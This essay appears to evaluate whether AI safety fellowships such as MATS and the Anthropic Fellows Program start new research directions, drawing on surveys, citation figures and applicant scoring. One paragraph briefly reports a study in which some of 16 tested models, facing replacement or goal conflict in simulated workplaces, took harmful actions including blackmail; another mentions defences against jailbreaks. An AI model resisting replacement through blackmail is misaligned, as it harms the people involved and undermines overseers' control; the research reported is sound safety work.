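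Even accurate counts would give too favourable a picture, because alumni chose whether to respond. According to the front page, the survey over-represents engaged and successful alumni, and the 2024 extension shows how large this effect could be. Of the 36 fellows who took part in the extension, only four appeared in the 2025 analysis with it as their latest cohort, and all four reported working at AI safety organisations. When MATS followed up with the extension fellows about five months after it ended, 18 responded. Of these, 61% were working full time on AI safety and 17% had no job. Some of those without jobs may have found work by 2025, but we can infer very little about the other 32 fellows from four responses.

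### Surveys during the program

MATS has come closer to asking about originality in the surveys it runs during the program. In winter 2023–24, fellows rated their "research taste" from 1 to 10 at the start and end. A score of 8 meant they could usually identify and pursue fruitful research directions independently. The average rating rose by 1.35 points, compared with 1.53 for technical skill and 1.93 for knowledge of the field. Mentors rated their fellows' taste at 7.2 on average halfway through.

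These results suggest that fellows improved at choosing what to work on, though less than at learning what others were working on. But the evidence is weak, because people who have just finished a program they enjoyed may overestimate how much they learned. Even if fellows did get better at finding fruitful directions, the results don't show whether they found any that other groups took up.

Mentors also judged what their fellows could achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 43 of the 56 fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 9 could found a research organisation. The list of achievements did not include starting a new line of research.

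In its discussion of the summer 2023 cohort, MATS said it expected more impact from its fellows' later careers than from their research in the program. It often valued that research mainly as a way for them to become better researchers. Some mentors put little weight on results and encouraged fellows to change projects frequently to develop better judgement. Changing projects frequently may be good training, but it is a poor way to develop a new method far enough for other groups to use.

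### How often a project starts a direction

In its announcement for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS reported program-wide totals of 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and more than 7,400 citations. It also reported an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. In June 2026, when advertising its autumn cohort on the mailing list DMANET (2026), MATS reported more than 500 researchers, more than 200 papers and more than 12,300 citations.

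MATS papers average about 60 citations each, which is impressive for a program made up mostly of newcomers. But MATS counts papers that its participants co-authored, including the one on emergent misalignment, regardless of who had the idea.

A rough estimate can still put the famous cases in proportion. If three to five of about 150 papers started research directions, the rate is:

3 / 150 = 2%

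5 / 150 ≈ 3%

With 200 papers, the share would be 1.5% to 2.5%. It depends more on what counts as starting a direction than on the number of papers. A generous list might include the work on steering, sparse autoencoders, refusal, the reversal curse and emergent misalignment. But the central ideas in the papers on sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment came from work outside the program, so applying the four tests strictly gives a lower number.

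The estimate could rise over time. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports an average of 41.7 citations per fellow for people whose latest cohort was winter 2023–24, compared with 2.2 for the cohort just before summer 2026. A recent project may already have started a new research direction, but other groups have had little time to respond.

Most of the other 97% of papers were not attempts to start a direction, so the estimate should not be read as a failure rate. These papers tested a method, extended it to a new setting or found its limits, and a field needs many papers like them. Suppose a research direction counts as one only after 20 further papers have pursued it, and every paper belongs to one direction. Then at most one paper in 21, or about 5%, can have started a direction. A single program could exceed this figure if other groups did most of the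 follow-up work, but the field as a whole could not.

The rate also can't show whether MATS is more or less original than a laboratory. That would require counting the laboratory's papers in the same way, and even then the comparison could easily mislead. A laboratory that tried 70 ideas, published the 20 best and started one new direction would have a rate of 5% per paper but below 1.5% per idea. MATS wants its fellows to publish because they need a record for their next job, so its total probably includes more modest papers.

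### Fellows who work on their host's agenda

The Anthropic Fellows Program openly follows Anthropic's priorities. Since early 2025, more than 200 people have taken part, and more than 65% of them have published work from their fellowship, according to the company. More than 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full time.

One project produced open-source tools for circuit tracing, a method for following the steps a model takes internally to produce an output. The method creates an attribution graph, which shows only some of these steps. A researcher can use the graph to guess which features matter, then change the value of one and check whether the output changes as expected. The fellows' release let researchers outside Anthropic do this on supported models.

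This work continued Anthropic's long-running effort to find and study features. The fellows made that research easier for others to take up, much as Cunningham's team did for sparse autoencoders. A fellowship can therefore help a research direction spread even if the host started it.

Another fellow worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Blocking them one at a time can't keep up with attackers, who can keep producing variations. The fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes this as a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections against misuse. Few fellowship projects have had such a direct practical use. But Anthropic's adoption of a solution to its own problem isn't evidence that other groups changed what they worked on.

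Fellows working on the host's agenda can still produce surprising results. Fellows tested 16 models from different companies in simulated workplaces where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some took harmful actions, including blackmail. Subliminal learning, another surprising result, came from this program.

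Anthropic's fellows also each get about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months, which is more than most newcomers could afford. In summer 2026, MATS offered a computing budget of $12,000 for its 12-week program. The extra money allows more ambitious experiments, but mostly on questions that Anthropic has chosen.

### Do mentors leave room for new ideas?

There is an argument that mentor-led programs must mostly follow existing agendas. Mentors usually need an established research record to be selected, and they then pick fellows who suit their work. Fellows have only a few months, and most need a publication. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, more than 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Extending work the mentor already understands is a safer way to get a paper than trying a new idea that may fail.

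Selection can also favour people who fit in. For the empirical track in summer 2026, MATS scored applicants with this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The program first multiplied each applicant's research skills score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants both get 8 out of 10 for research skills and 7 for everything else, the one with directly relevant experience scores 7.5 overall and the one from a distant field scores 5.9. Only about the top 600 went on to apply to streams.

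This is a reasonable way to find people who can start work quickly. But people from distant fields are the most likely to bring questions that nobody in AI safety is asking. The research on belief states came from two people who knew a branch of physics that few AI researchers had studied.

People usually reply that mentors give fellows the ideas they find interesting but too risky or time-consuming to pursue themselves. This makes sense, because supervising a risky project for a few hours a week takes much less of a mentor's time than working on it for ten weeks. MATS collected some evidence for this in winter 2023–24. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a mentor, said he had made progress on ideas he thought were important "but didn't have time for". Another mentor said that a project on benchmarking interpretability methods would not otherwise have happened.

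MATS also asked mentors for the biggest result of their mentoring there. One answered "the whole line of steering vectors" and the maze work from the winter 2022 cohort. MATS didn't name this mentor, but it was almost certainly Turner, who had led that work and was mentoring again. He should know whether he would have done the maze study without fellows, but the similar method from Li's group at Harvard suggests that steering didn't depend on that study.

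Far fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS thought that first-time mentors had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks. Nearly all the mentors also said that taking on another fellow would leave them less time for their own projects.

Risky ideas of this kind still come from the mentor. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows reported total creative control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or received an assigned project, and the rest were somewhere in between. Even the fellows with total control had chosen a mentor first.

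The extension offers more freedom. Sara Price, a 2024 fellow, called it the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time "to explore independently" and to work with people from other streams. About 75% of the fellows in that extension published their research in some form. However, admission required a good research plan and a mentor's endorsement, so fellows spent much of the extension finishing projects from the main program.

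Mentorship may also replace ideas that fellows would have pursued on their own. In winter 2023–24, 24% of fellows said they would probably have done alignment research without a mentor if MATS had not existed. Most of that research would presumably have led to no useful results, and one fellow said their work would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice. But program records would not show whether any of these fellows gave up a good idea to join a mentor's stream.
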